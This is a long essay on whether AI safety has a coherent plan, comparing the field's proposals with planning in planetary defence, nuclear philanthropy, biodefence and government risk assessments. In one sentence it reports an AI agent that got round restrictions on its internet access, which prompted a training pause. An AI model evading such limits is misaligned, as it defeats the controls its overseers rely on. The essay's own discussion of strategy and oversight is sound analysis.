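Two of the other methods produced more specific ideas. One, borrowed from business, was to match the field's strengths with the weaknesses of careless actors. For example, a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so it may be possible to cut off a dangerous developer's supply. The other was to collect the best arguments that AI will turn out fine and try to make them true. If the argument is that governments will act after a serious accident, somebody should write the policies before the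 accident.

### The unwritten plan of 2024

Some people did share a plan in 2024, although few outsiders would have known where to find it. It appears in *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts by someone who helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In an RSP, an AI company commits to testing its models and to stopping if it finds dangerous abilities that its safeguards cannot handle.

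As the author understood it, the plan had three steps. The first was to buy time, mainly by getting companies to adopt RSPs, since a complete halt seemed politically impossible. The second was to build AI systems that could perhaps double or triple researchers' productivity but were weak enough for people to control with fairly improvised methods. The third was to use those systems to help solve the technical and political problems of superintelligence, which humans probably could not solve alone in time. The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise when they reached it.

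People acted on this plan. The author thought the community had invested heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to control existing models, and had also explored ambitious research that AI systems might later take over.

#### What failed

By early 2026 the author had become more pessimistic for several reasons. Other companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had since substantially loosened its own. AI was improving so fast that nobody could rule out the near-complete automation of coding by 2028, which left less time for everything else. None of the ambitious research programmes had produced a major success. The US administration opposed much of the AI safety agenda and had made international cooperation harder.

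The failure of voluntary commitments damaged the plan's logic the most. The commitments were supposed to provide time for the other two steps, and the plan had few other ways to gain it. One alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead that it could slow down, but the author recalled this as a distant second choice.

The author also thought that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now worked at Anthropic, and that AI safety hardly existed independently of the company. A commenter called this an exaggeration because there are plenty of other organisations. Another thought it was plausible for technical research but false for governance and public opinion. Technical researchers outside the large companies are at a disadvantage because many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models.

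*Have we already lost?* concluded that the answer was still no. Anthropic's models had become competitive with OpenAI's, which made it more realistic to plan around a careful company at the frontier. By early 2026, improvised methods for aligning and controlling AI had worked on more capable systems than some people had expected, and the American public was still very sceptical of AI. The piece lists Anthropic's success as both good and bad news, because it was part of the plan but also left much of the field dependent on one company's judgement.

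#### Whose plan it was

One reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", not the whole field's plan. They pointed out that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent much of its effort making sure other plans could go ahead too.

This would explain why the roughly 30 people Riggs asked for the plan in the same year did not agree on what it was. A well-connected network could follow the plan without publishing it, while people working nearby had never heard it described. Because nobody had written it down as the field's plan, outsiders also had little chance to point out that the third step had almost no content.

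### Plan A

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026. The group's earlier *AI 2027* described a path to disaster but did not set out what people should do. The group calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

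In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with the lead researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain how the delay works. The two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow, and each can verify that the other complies. They then spend a cautious decade aligning AI, spreading power over it widely and keeping their decisions reversible. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

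Plan A names its main actors and goes through the years one at a time, with more than a dozen supplements on implementation. It makes a very generous assumption, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*: America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. This is a fair way to test whether good American policy could succeed against resistance from abroad. But the plan doesn't explain how anyone would get the American government to make good choices for a decade, which is what an advocacy group in Washington would need help with.

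Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for publishing Plan A, and the one Alexander remembers most is that it is supposed to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or cut safety rules, voters can ask where the proposal is supposed to lead and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's. The plan could therefore be valuable even if no government follows it.

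The first reactions were mixed. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. In a discussion thread also titled *AI 2040*, Tremlett (2026) invited EA Forum members to comment, and one replied that they had always struggled to understand who such documents were for. But *AI 2027* did reach some politicians, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

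### Adoption and upkeep

| Plan | Who has to act | Evidence of adoption | Later work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs's draft | Not specified | A few comments | He proposed that forum users vote on changes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Policymakers | A lobbying campaign based on it | ControlAI's DIP |
| BlueDot's milestones | Different groups for each | None known | Notes on method |
| The 2024 plan | AI companies, researchers and donors | Large investments of money and careers | A critical review in 2026 |
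| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments | Press coverage and debate | Suggestions for further work, then draft ideas for regulation |

The 2024 plan influenced what people in the field did more than any other, even though it was the only one nobody had published as a plan. The people who believed in it could hire staff, give grants or change jobs without anyone else's agreement. Most of the published plans require action from governments their authors have no power over, or from organisations that never agreed to take part. Riggs also complained that nobody he met, even in AI governance, had heard of Convergence Analysis's plan.

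Of the published plans, ControlAI's has the best evidence of adoption. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that the campaign had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won 112 supporters. Alfour originated the DIP, so these are the campaign's own figures. He thinks other policy groups worry too much about looking respectable, when the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Judging by these figures, a direct approach seems to put off fewer politicians than those groups feared. But signing up as a supporter is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a ban, and a British ban would not stop an American or Chinese company.

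Plans also go out of date quickly. Riggs wanted a living document, and proposed that anyone who found a flaw should offer something better, so that the best plan would stand until somebody improved on it. A website called AI-Plans already lets people post plans and vote on them. A reader who checked it after seeing Riggs's post found only one plan with a score above zero, which suggests that criticism is easier to get than better plans.

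*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) ran into the same difficulty. It argues that the field needs several plans, each covering the ways the others could fail, and that AI companies should publish what they will do if a step in their main plan does not work. The author wrote most of the post soon after April 2025, took another year to finish it, and was no longer sure that its account of the companies' plans was correct. An individual with other work to do can easily be delayed this long. The AI Futures Project, which has paid staff, published suggestions for further work the day after releasing Plan A and tentative proposals for American regulation within a month.

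### Proposals from inside AI companies

AI companies can carry out part of a plan themselves because they decide what to train and release. In 2026, people at these companies made proposals about the pace of development, including the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and set out three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.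 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to any of the steps.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited a delay to one of Meta's models and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Companies would find it difficult to coordinate their pace without Meta, since a company that keeps going could catch up with those that pause.

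Some companies slowed down or accepted new checks in the following weeks, but not through an agreement on pace. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to a 20 September incident in which an AI agent got round restrictions on its internet access. At the end of the month, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

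The first of Amodei's steps is the only one a company can take alone, and the only one that drew firm promises. Its value depends partly on whether the evaluators can publish what they find and whether a bad result would delay a release.

Unlike an outside planner, a chief executive knows what his company is about to build and can commit it to a sacrifice that makes similar commitments less risky for rivals. But his position also makes him a poor judge of how much the industry should slow down. Anthropic was two months from selling shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared. A company near the front would benefit from a slowdown that preserved the current ranking, but not from one that required it to stop first. Amodei's proposal could still be right, but someone without these interests would have to decide how long a pause should last and who should pause first.

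*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, calls for a globally coordinated halt. It argues that policymakers would need advice from experts on making chips, building data centres and checking whether foreign governments comply, but that there is no reason to give a vote or a veto to the companies whose work the halt would stop. Excluding the companies would remove the conflict of interest, but governments would still need information that only the companies have, such as how capable their unreleased models are. Independent evaluators inside the companies could supply some of it if they were free to report to a government.

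## How other risk fields and governments assign the task

US law assigns some catastrophe planning to a named agency or official. NASA must find dangerous asteroids, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on global catastrophic risks collectively. In nuclear risk and biosecurity, a foundation and a private commission took on part of the planning themselves. These arrangements differ in who holds the mandate, who pays, what they produce and whether others must follow it.

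### Planetary defence

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come close to Earth's orbit. One about 10 kilometres wide probably wiped out the dinosaurs. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90% of the ones at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region.

NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The office funds telescope surveys and test missions, and holds exercises with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In 2022 one of its missions changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

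The office must also alert senior NASA officials if an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Those officials then notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed this threshold in January 2025, with a possible impact in December 2032. NASA had settled years earlier who should warn whom, so it didn't have to work this out before notifying the government and the United Nations. By February, further observations had reduced the estimated risk to almost nothing.

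#### The national plan

The federal government also has a plan that covers every agency involved, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023). It has six goals for the following ten years, such as better detection and more international cooperation. Each goal has a list of actions, each with a recommended lead agency and a rough deadline. For example, a giant radar antenna at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had been lost, so one action is for the National Science Foundation to lead a study, within two years, of which agencies need deep-space radar.

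This comes closer to BlueDot's definition of a plan than most AI safety plans do. But the plan commits no money. Agencies have to find the resources through the normal budget process, where the actions compete with the agencies' other work.

#### A mandate with one full-time official

NASA missed the 2020 deadline. By April 2025 it had found only an estimated 45% of the objects at least 140 metres wide. The inspector general's auditors blamed a lack of money and a weak management structure. In May 2025 the office had only one full-time civil servant, and its part-time staff brought the total to about three full-time equivalents.

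NASA's own strategy for carrying out the national plan has eight goals and 42 action items. It assigns them to offices, but often not to particular people. The auditors found that some offices did not know they had a role, and others did not know who on their staff was responsible. Several goals were too vague to measure. An internal study of how NASA organised planetary defence had identified many of the same problems in 2023, but NASA never released it because its writers expected senior managers to object.

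Funding was also unreliable. NASA's next asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor, needed $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023 but received $90 million. Largely because of such shortfalls, its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028. More recently, Congress provided $300 million for the telescope in 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. AGU (2026) reported that a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for 2027.

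NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that planetary defence funding will fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once most of the work on the telescope is complete. The auditors warned that NASA might then launch no further planetary defence missions. NASA's managers wanted a detailed long-term plan before they promised more money, but the office found it hard to write one without knowing its future budget.

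David, a Space.com columnist, describes a debate over whether the US Space Force, which has a much larger new budget, should take over the mandate.

#### Why asteroids are easier

Planetary defence has an unusually good measure of success. NASA estimates how many objects of each size exist and counts how many it has found. It had found 24% of the larger ones by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, a rise of about two percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 90% in about 2048. The NEO Surveyor telescope is supposed to reach 90% within 12 years of starting work, so it might get there most of a decade sooner. Nobody could make a similar calculation for AI safety, where people disagree about the size of the risk and what would reduce it.

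The measure also let Congress see that NASA had missed the target, and in 2022 Congress ordered annual reports until NASA meets it. Searching for asteroids threatens no commercial interests, few people object to it, and finding an asteroid doesn't change its course. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA.

However, most of the remaining work is on objects that would cause smaller disasters. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide, the size that could have global effects, and none of those found is a current threat. An existential-risk planner might therefore move on to another hazard, but NASA's mandate requires it to keep working on this one.

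### Nuclear risk and the MacArthur Foundation

Governments control nuclear weapons and negotiate the treaties that limit them. Much of the independent research on reducing nuclear risk, and many of the unofficial talks between rival countries, depend on a few foundations for funding. One of the largest was the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, which funded the field for more than three decades.

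In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation's board approved a strategy called Nuclear Challenges, one of the foundation's "Big Bets". It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations.

The strategy had a theory of change, an account of how the grants would lead to the goal. Grantees would develop policies, build relationships between governments and strengthen the field. By 2025, this would help to stabilise the treaties and norms that govern nuclear weapons. Governments would then negotiate an agreement on uranium and plutonium by 2030. So MacArthur had an end point, steps and dates, which many field-level plans lack, and it had the money for its own part.

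#### The evaluation

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to check whether the plan was working. In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) found good evidence for the plan's early steps. Grantees had produced credible proposals and kept talks between governments going. They had also contributed to several national decisions, such as closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina and researching submarine reactors that would not need weapons-grade fuel.

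The later steps looked much less likely. The United States had withdrawn from three major agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal, and the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the strategy began. The evaluators saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to a stable system by 2025, or to the agreement planned for 2030. They thought the cause might be the political situation, gaps in the theory of change, or both. Civil society groups could advise officials and arrange discussions, but the treaties depended on presidents and other national leaders.

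Because MacArthur had a written theory of change, the evaluators could identify the step at which the argument broke down, which would have been much harder with a collection of separate grants. Their finding concerned MacArthur's strategy and did not show that nuclear grantmaking in general was ineffective. They left open whether better conditions and a revised strategy could restore progress.

#### The effect of the exit

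MacArthur decided to leave the field. Its staff explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they had seen no clear way to reach their goals in the time available. The evaluation was probably only part of the reason. The foundation had a new president with other priorities, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation, so the programme had few defenders inside MacArthur.

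The MacArthur Foundation wound down its nuclear funding through a final programme of about $30 million, which ended in 2024 and included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations that much of the field relied on. *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on 62 interviews with grantees, experts and funders, reports that nearly half of the ten had found some replacement funding, but most still worried about whether they could keep working as they had. A few grantees of the final programme observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

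*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. That is perhaps a sixth of the field's philanthropic funding. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* reported that grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

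The Hewlett Foundation, another large funder, left the nuclear field before MacArthur did. It started a nuclear initiative in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes the initiative as time-limited from the start. According to N Square's *After Eight*, the two foundations had also joined three others to set up N Square, a project to encourage new ways of working on nuclear risk. Joining the project did not commit any of the five to stay in the field.

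The 2024 evaluation found that after three decades of MacArthur's support, the field had vast knowledge but no shared identity, and its main organisations mostly worked on their own. A big funder can pay for a field's work without leaving behind anyone who will plan it. In the evaluation, MacArthur's staff advise funders to plan their exit from the beginning and keep coordinating with other funders. This advice may be useful to Coefficient Giving, which has a similar position in AI safety.

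### A private blueprint for biodefence

In the United States, no single agency is responsible for every biological threat. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private, donor-funded group of former officials and politicians, tried to write a plan covering all such threats. In 2015 it published a national blueprint with 33 recommendations for Congress and the executive branch.

The government met at least one important recommendation from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, its third, by releasing a national biodefence strategy in 2018. But George (2023), the Commission's executive director, told Congress that before COVID-19 officials had addressed most of the recommendations only partly or not at all. *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), a new edition from the Commission, contains 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

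In the preface to that edition, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claims that COVID-19 would have killed fewer people if the United States had acted quickly on its original 33 recommendations. This is plausible for at least some of them, but the Commission is judging its own advice. Countries with detailed pandemic plans also suffered badly, and a plan does not show how leaders will behave in a crisis.

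The official strategy had a similar problem. According to an article republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), every administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan against biological threats. Congress has never fully funded one, and no administration has fully carried one out. The Commission persuaded the government to write a plan, but not to fund it or carry it out in full. Organisations that lobby for a national AI strategy could get the same result.

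### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk across fields. They must consult many other agencies, including NASA and the Treasury.

Pielke (2024) quotes the Act's definitions in *Global Existential Risks*. Existential risk means a potential outcome "that would result in human extinction", which leaves out permanent disasters that some people survive. Global catastrophic risk covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale. A lasting worldwide dictatorship might therefore count as a global catastrophic risk under the Act, but not as an existential risk.

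#### What the Act required

The legal text in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823* required a report to several congressional committees by 23 December 2023 and every ten years after that. According to PolicyRisk, the report had to estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, analyse individual threats, explain the assessment's limits and suggest how the government could assess these risks better. The report resembles the integrated assessment that Baum and Barrett had proposed at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but federal officials were legally required to produce it.

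The Act also called for an annex to the government's emergency plans on catastrophes, including how to meet people's basic needs. FEMA and its partners would then have to test the strategy in an exercise. The U.S. Code sets the deadline for the exercise at one year after the annex is added, so a delay to the annex would also delay the test.

According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have created an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. Under the final law, two officials with many other duties coordinate the work instead. A standing committee might have followed up on the findings between reports, although NASA's experience suggests it would also have needed staff and specific people assigned to do this.

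#### What RAND delivered

The US Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the analysis of global catastrophic risk to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The department published it at the end of October 2024, about ten months late.

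Congress therefore got a single official document that considered AI alongside nuclear war and supervolcanoes, something few existential-risk institutes have produced. But the Act did not ask for a recommendation on how to divide money among the six risks. An official who accepted every finding would still need to know how much it costs to reduce each risk, and no agency has to change its budget in response.

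Follow-up was harder because the assessment appeared days before a presidential election that changed the administration. The US Agency for International Development, one of the agencies on the Act's consultation list, has since closed. The legal duty remains, but the next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval may be reasonable for supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI. In late 2024 the best AI models could complete some software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and by 2026 they could complete ones that take most of a day or more.

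Even so, the arrangement is unusual. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the Act a blueprint for this kind of assessment but argues that no government is yet making a systematic effort to understand these risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also commissioned a much more frequent assessment of AI alone. The International AI Safety Report began with the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and its advisory panel has members from some 30 countries and several international bodies. The British government provides its secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

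The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well methods for managing those risks work. Because it does not recommend policies, it is easier for countries that disagree about regulation to support it, and for experts to say where the evidence is weak without having to defend a law. In Convergence Analysis's terms, it is "informing research", one of the inputs to a strategy.

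A minister can learn from the report that a safeguard is unreliable. But because the report makes no recommendations, someone in each government still has to decide whether to fund a better safeguard, restrict the models that need it, or spend the money on pandemic preparedness.

| Arrangement | Who holds the mandate | Who pays | What it produces | Must others follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defence | NASA, by law | Congress | Surveys, warnings and test missions | Agencies have assigned actions, but no guaranteed money |
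| MacArthur's nuclear strategy | Nobody; the foundation set its own goal | The foundation | Grants based on a theory of change | Only grantees, for the work in their grants |
| Biodefence blueprint | Nobody; the Commission volunteered | Private donors | Recommendations | No |
| The 2022 Act | Two senior federal officials | The federal government | A risk assessment every ten years | Agencies have to contribute, but need not act on the findings |
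| International AI Safety Report | A chair and experts, on behalf of governments | Mainly the British government | A regular summary of the evidence | No |

NASA has the strongest mandate in the table, but even NASA cannot make Congress fund its targets. The government's main advantage over a private planner is that it can continue a task after the people who wanted it have left. Congress ordered NEO Surveyor 17 years after setting the original target, whereas MacArthur ended its nuclear strategy about six years after its board approved it.

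### Backbone organisations and collective impact

A group of organisations can also create a coordinator by agreement, without a law or a dominant funder. The best-known version of this idea comes from local social programmes. In a 2011 article, the consultants John Kania and Mark Kramer described how schools, charities, businesses and officials in a city could work together on a problem too large for any one of them, such as poor education. They called the approach collective impact and gave it five conditions:

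- The participants agree on a common agenda, including what the problem is and how they will approach it.
- They measure results in the same way.
- Each does different work that supports the others' work.
- They communicate continuously.
- A "backbone organisation" with its own staff supports the whole effort.

The backbone arranges meetings, collects data and keeps track of what everyone has promised to do. Kania and Kramer thought collaborations often failed because the participants were too busy running their own organisations to do this work. The backbone cannot give them orders. Its role resembles that of the researcher who keeps a public list of AI safety projects, except that the participants have agreed to it and somebody pays for it.

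The approach can also work nationally. The United States Breastfeeding Committee acts as the backbone for a coalition of 50 healthcare organisations, and this coalition is closer than a single city to an existential-risk field in size and structure.

#### The study of 25 sites

In 2018 ORS Impact, which had begun evaluating MacArthur's nuclear strategy the year before, published *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* with Spark Policy Institute. The researchers examined 25 initiatives in the United States and Canada, and visited eight of them, to learn how far and under what conditions the collective impact approach changed local institutions and improved results for the people it was meant to help.

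The Collective Impact Forum's summary *When Is Collective Impact Most Impactful* reports that collective impact "undoubtedly contributed" to the desired improvement at all eight sites visited. This is encouraging because improving results for a whole population is much harder than holding good meetings.

All 25 sites in the study used collective impact, so the researchers could not compare them with similar places that had tried something else, or nothing. The study could show that the approach helped in some places, but not how often it fails or whether the same money would have done more if each organisation had spent it separately. The Collective Impact Forum, which exists to promote the approach, commissioned the study, though it asked for an independent assessment.

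*Building Impact* (Riehl, Henig and colleagues, 2019), from a separate project, reached a more cautious conclusion. It studied eight local education initiatives between 2015 and 2017, using more than 290 interviews and observations, and found that they had a calming influence on their cities and "show promise".

Critics have also objected to the model itself. *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the model's promoters responded in 2016 by adding principles on equity, community involvement, shared leadership and local conditions. The original five conditions had largely neglected these. A backbone that answers mainly to large institutions and donors can leave out the people its decisions affect. Members of the EA community made a similar complaint to the Meta Coordination Forum.

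### What small communities could copy

NASA's practice of deciding in advance who will do what in a foreseeable emergency is the easiest to copy. Existential-risk funders could agree, for example, that any donor who supplies more than a tenth of a field's money will give two years' notice before leaving, and that a named person will then contact the affected organisations. This would have helped MacArthur's grantees, and it would not require agreement on a plan for the whole field.

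A community could also name a lead for each shared task. The audit of NASA suggests naming a person as well as an organisation, since an office's staff can easily forget that the job is theirs. The lead would need a deadline and somebody outside the organisation to check the results. ORS Impact checked MacArthur's results at the foundation's request, and the inspector general checks NASA's whether or not NASA requests it. Private organisations usually get the weaker kind of check, done only on request, because they can decline an evaluation or keep the results to themselves.

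A backbone organisation could be small. NASA's office does much of its coordinating with the equivalent of three full-time employees, though its auditors thought this was too few. Two or three people could maintain a shared list of who is working on what in AI safety. Several donors should share the cost. If Coefficient Giving were the only funder, other organisations might treat the backbone's requests as hints about their next grant, and the backbone would close if Coefficient Giving changed direction.

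Collective impact depends on a common agenda, however, and the people who want to ban superintelligence do not share one with those who want to build it safely. A backbone organisation would have a better chance with a narrower task that both groups agree on. For instance, many people in both AI safety and biosecurity want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and a small coalition could work on this without settling the dispute over superintelligence.

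Measurement is the hardest part to transfer. A city can check its exam results every year, and NASA can count asteroids, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction directly. A field can still measure intermediate steps, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen every order, but that share indicates progress only if screening reduces the risk. By contrast, once astronomers know that an asteroid's orbit is harmless, nobody has to worry about that asteroid for the next century.

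## Whether a field should have a central plan

Hardly anyone objects to NASA having a plan for asteroids. People in AI safety disagree about much more, including whether a single plan for their field would do any good. Brandon Riggs argued for one in his 2025 post. Will MacAskill, writing about effective altruism in 2023, leaned towards less centralisation but said he was very unsure. The case for a central plan depends on four claims:

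- Organisations that plan separately leave important gaps.
- A shared plan would reveal those gaps.
- People would change what they do because of the plan.
- The gain would be greater than the cost of everyone making the same mistake.

The case fails if any of them is false.

### The four claims

#### Separate efforts leave gaps

People sometimes fill gaps without a central plan. Emma Abele and James Aung thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was serving some student groups badly, so they set up the Global Challenges Project with money from Open Philanthropy. The founders of Probably Good, a careers service, thought 80,000 Hours lacked some important things. They received money from Open Philanthropy and encouragement from 80,000 Hours. MacAskill, who described both cases, also found other donors very keen to fund whatever they thought Open Philanthropy had overlooked.

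But these gaps were easy to notice, because students and job-seekers could say what they lacked. No similar group is asking for a way to enforce an AI treaty. In a market, a shortage raises prices and attracts new suppliers, and MacAskill acknowledged that nonprofits have no such signal. The claim is therefore most plausible for work whose beneficiaries don't know they need it, including much of the work on preventing a catastrophe.

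#### A shared plan would reveal them

Riggs imagined a craftsperson who spends months carving a door for a new community centre, then finds that the centre is designed as a pavilion with no walls. A visible plan would have prevented the waste. He thought even a bad plan would help, because people could see from its weak points where to work.

This assumes that the people who write the plan can identify the gaps, and an attempt in British science suggests that this is harder than it sounds. In 1945 the committee that advised on university funding asked the Royal Society to list neglected scientific subjects that universities should favour. The request came from the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry, which he recalled in *The Republic of Science* (1962) as vague and trivial. Darwin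 himself found the committees' reports "rather disappointing". A year later the Society sent universities seven main recommendations for new schools of research, without explaining how these should fit in with existing work. One was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, ever brought it to his attention.

The Royal Society's experience is a better argument against asking committees for lists than against looking for gaps. Polanyi had opposed the survey from the start, so he was not a neutral witness. The Society had no money to offer and nobody whose job was to follow up. Insiders in AI safety have named much more specific gaps, such as Karnofsky's deployment problem and the dozen policy proposals that Green-Lowe said nobody had drafted as legislation.

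#### People would act on it

MacAskill doubted further centralisation mainly because he thought it probably wouldn't work. A central body can't tax people or dismiss them from a movement. It can refuse them grants or invitations to events, but that would be a harsh response to someone who merely disagrees with a strategy. He also found it hard to think of anyone with the ability, desire and legitimacy to lead who had nothing more important to do. Riggs conceded that even people who agree with a plan may lack the skills or funding to change jobs.

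A plan could still influence people who have not yet chosen what to work on. The number of people working full-time in AI safety grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that growth continues, about half of the workforce two years from now will have joined in the meantime, even if nobody leaves. A plan that only newcomers followed could therefore change the field a great deal.

A dominant funder could also carry out a plan through its grants. MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for building the EA movement, and one commenter replied that this already sounded very centralised for something that calls itself a social movement. The objection that nobody could enforce a plan is therefore weaker if the main funder adopts the plan, though such a plan would also do the most damage if it were wrong.

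#### The gain would exceed the cost of shared error

Riggs listed this danger himself, calling a central plan a possible single point of failure. He answered that a good plan would set aside resources for alternatives. If the field would do best by trying many things, it should adopt that as its plan and decide how long to do so, perhaps two years.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the people who decide how much to set aside for alternatives may share the mistake those alternatives are meant to guard against. MacAskill worried that a movement could become locked into the views of its early thinkers, especially if people who disagree tend to leave. He also gave an argument for staying fairly centralised, which is that it keeps more options open because decentralising later may be easier than centralising. That argument is less convincing once hundreds of people have trained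 for the jobs in a particular plan.

The harm from a shared error depends on the task. Suppose five organisations each choose an approach to a problem, each with an independent 40% chance of choosing one that works. A central planner choosing one approach for all five would have a 70% chance.

| What success requires | Separate choices | Central choice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one organisation is right | 92% | 70% |
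| At least three organisations are right | 32% | 70% |

A method for detecting deception in AI models is closer to the first case, since one team can discover it and the others can copy it. A standard for screening DNA orders is closer to the second, because it protects people only if most suppliers follow it. A field could sensibly plan its standards centrally without doing the same for much of its research.

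### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi thought that scientists who choose their own problems are already coordinating. He contrasted them with women shelling peas, who would shell just as many if each worked in a separate room. Isolated scientists would soon run out of good problems, because new ones come from other people's results.

He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish as fast as possible. Giving each helper a share of the pieces would fail, since few of the pieces in any one share would fit together. Giving everyone a full set would achieve little more than the best helper could alone. The group would do best if everyone worked on the same puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever somebody placed a piece, the rest could look for the next step it made possible. A director who made all the decisions would limit the group to what one person could see.

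Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment, and regarded the market as another case of it, with producers adjusting to prices as scientists adjust to published results. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge some work next to their own speciality. These areas overlap, so a chain of people who understand their neighbours' work can maintain similar standards from astronomy to medicine. He concluded that central direction would nearly halt scientific progress.

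Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. One of Polanyi's own examples suggests why. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity, a few months before the atomic bomb provided one. Polanyi argued that nobody could have planned Einstein's work for its uses, but the bomb itself came from the Manhattan Project, a centrally directed programme with a definite goal and a deadline. Polanyi did not deny that such programmes could succeed. He explicitly excluded the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and accepted that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

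#### Feedback in existential-risk work

Polanyi set aside work that serves a goal outside science, which includes much existential-risk work. Mutual adjustment might still work here if people can see one another's results, recognise progress and have time to respond.

Technical AI safety meets these conditions fairly well. A researcher who publishes a method for controlling a model can expect others to test it on other models, and a failure gives researchers something to work on next. The main obstacles are private documents and the limits that AI companies place on publication.

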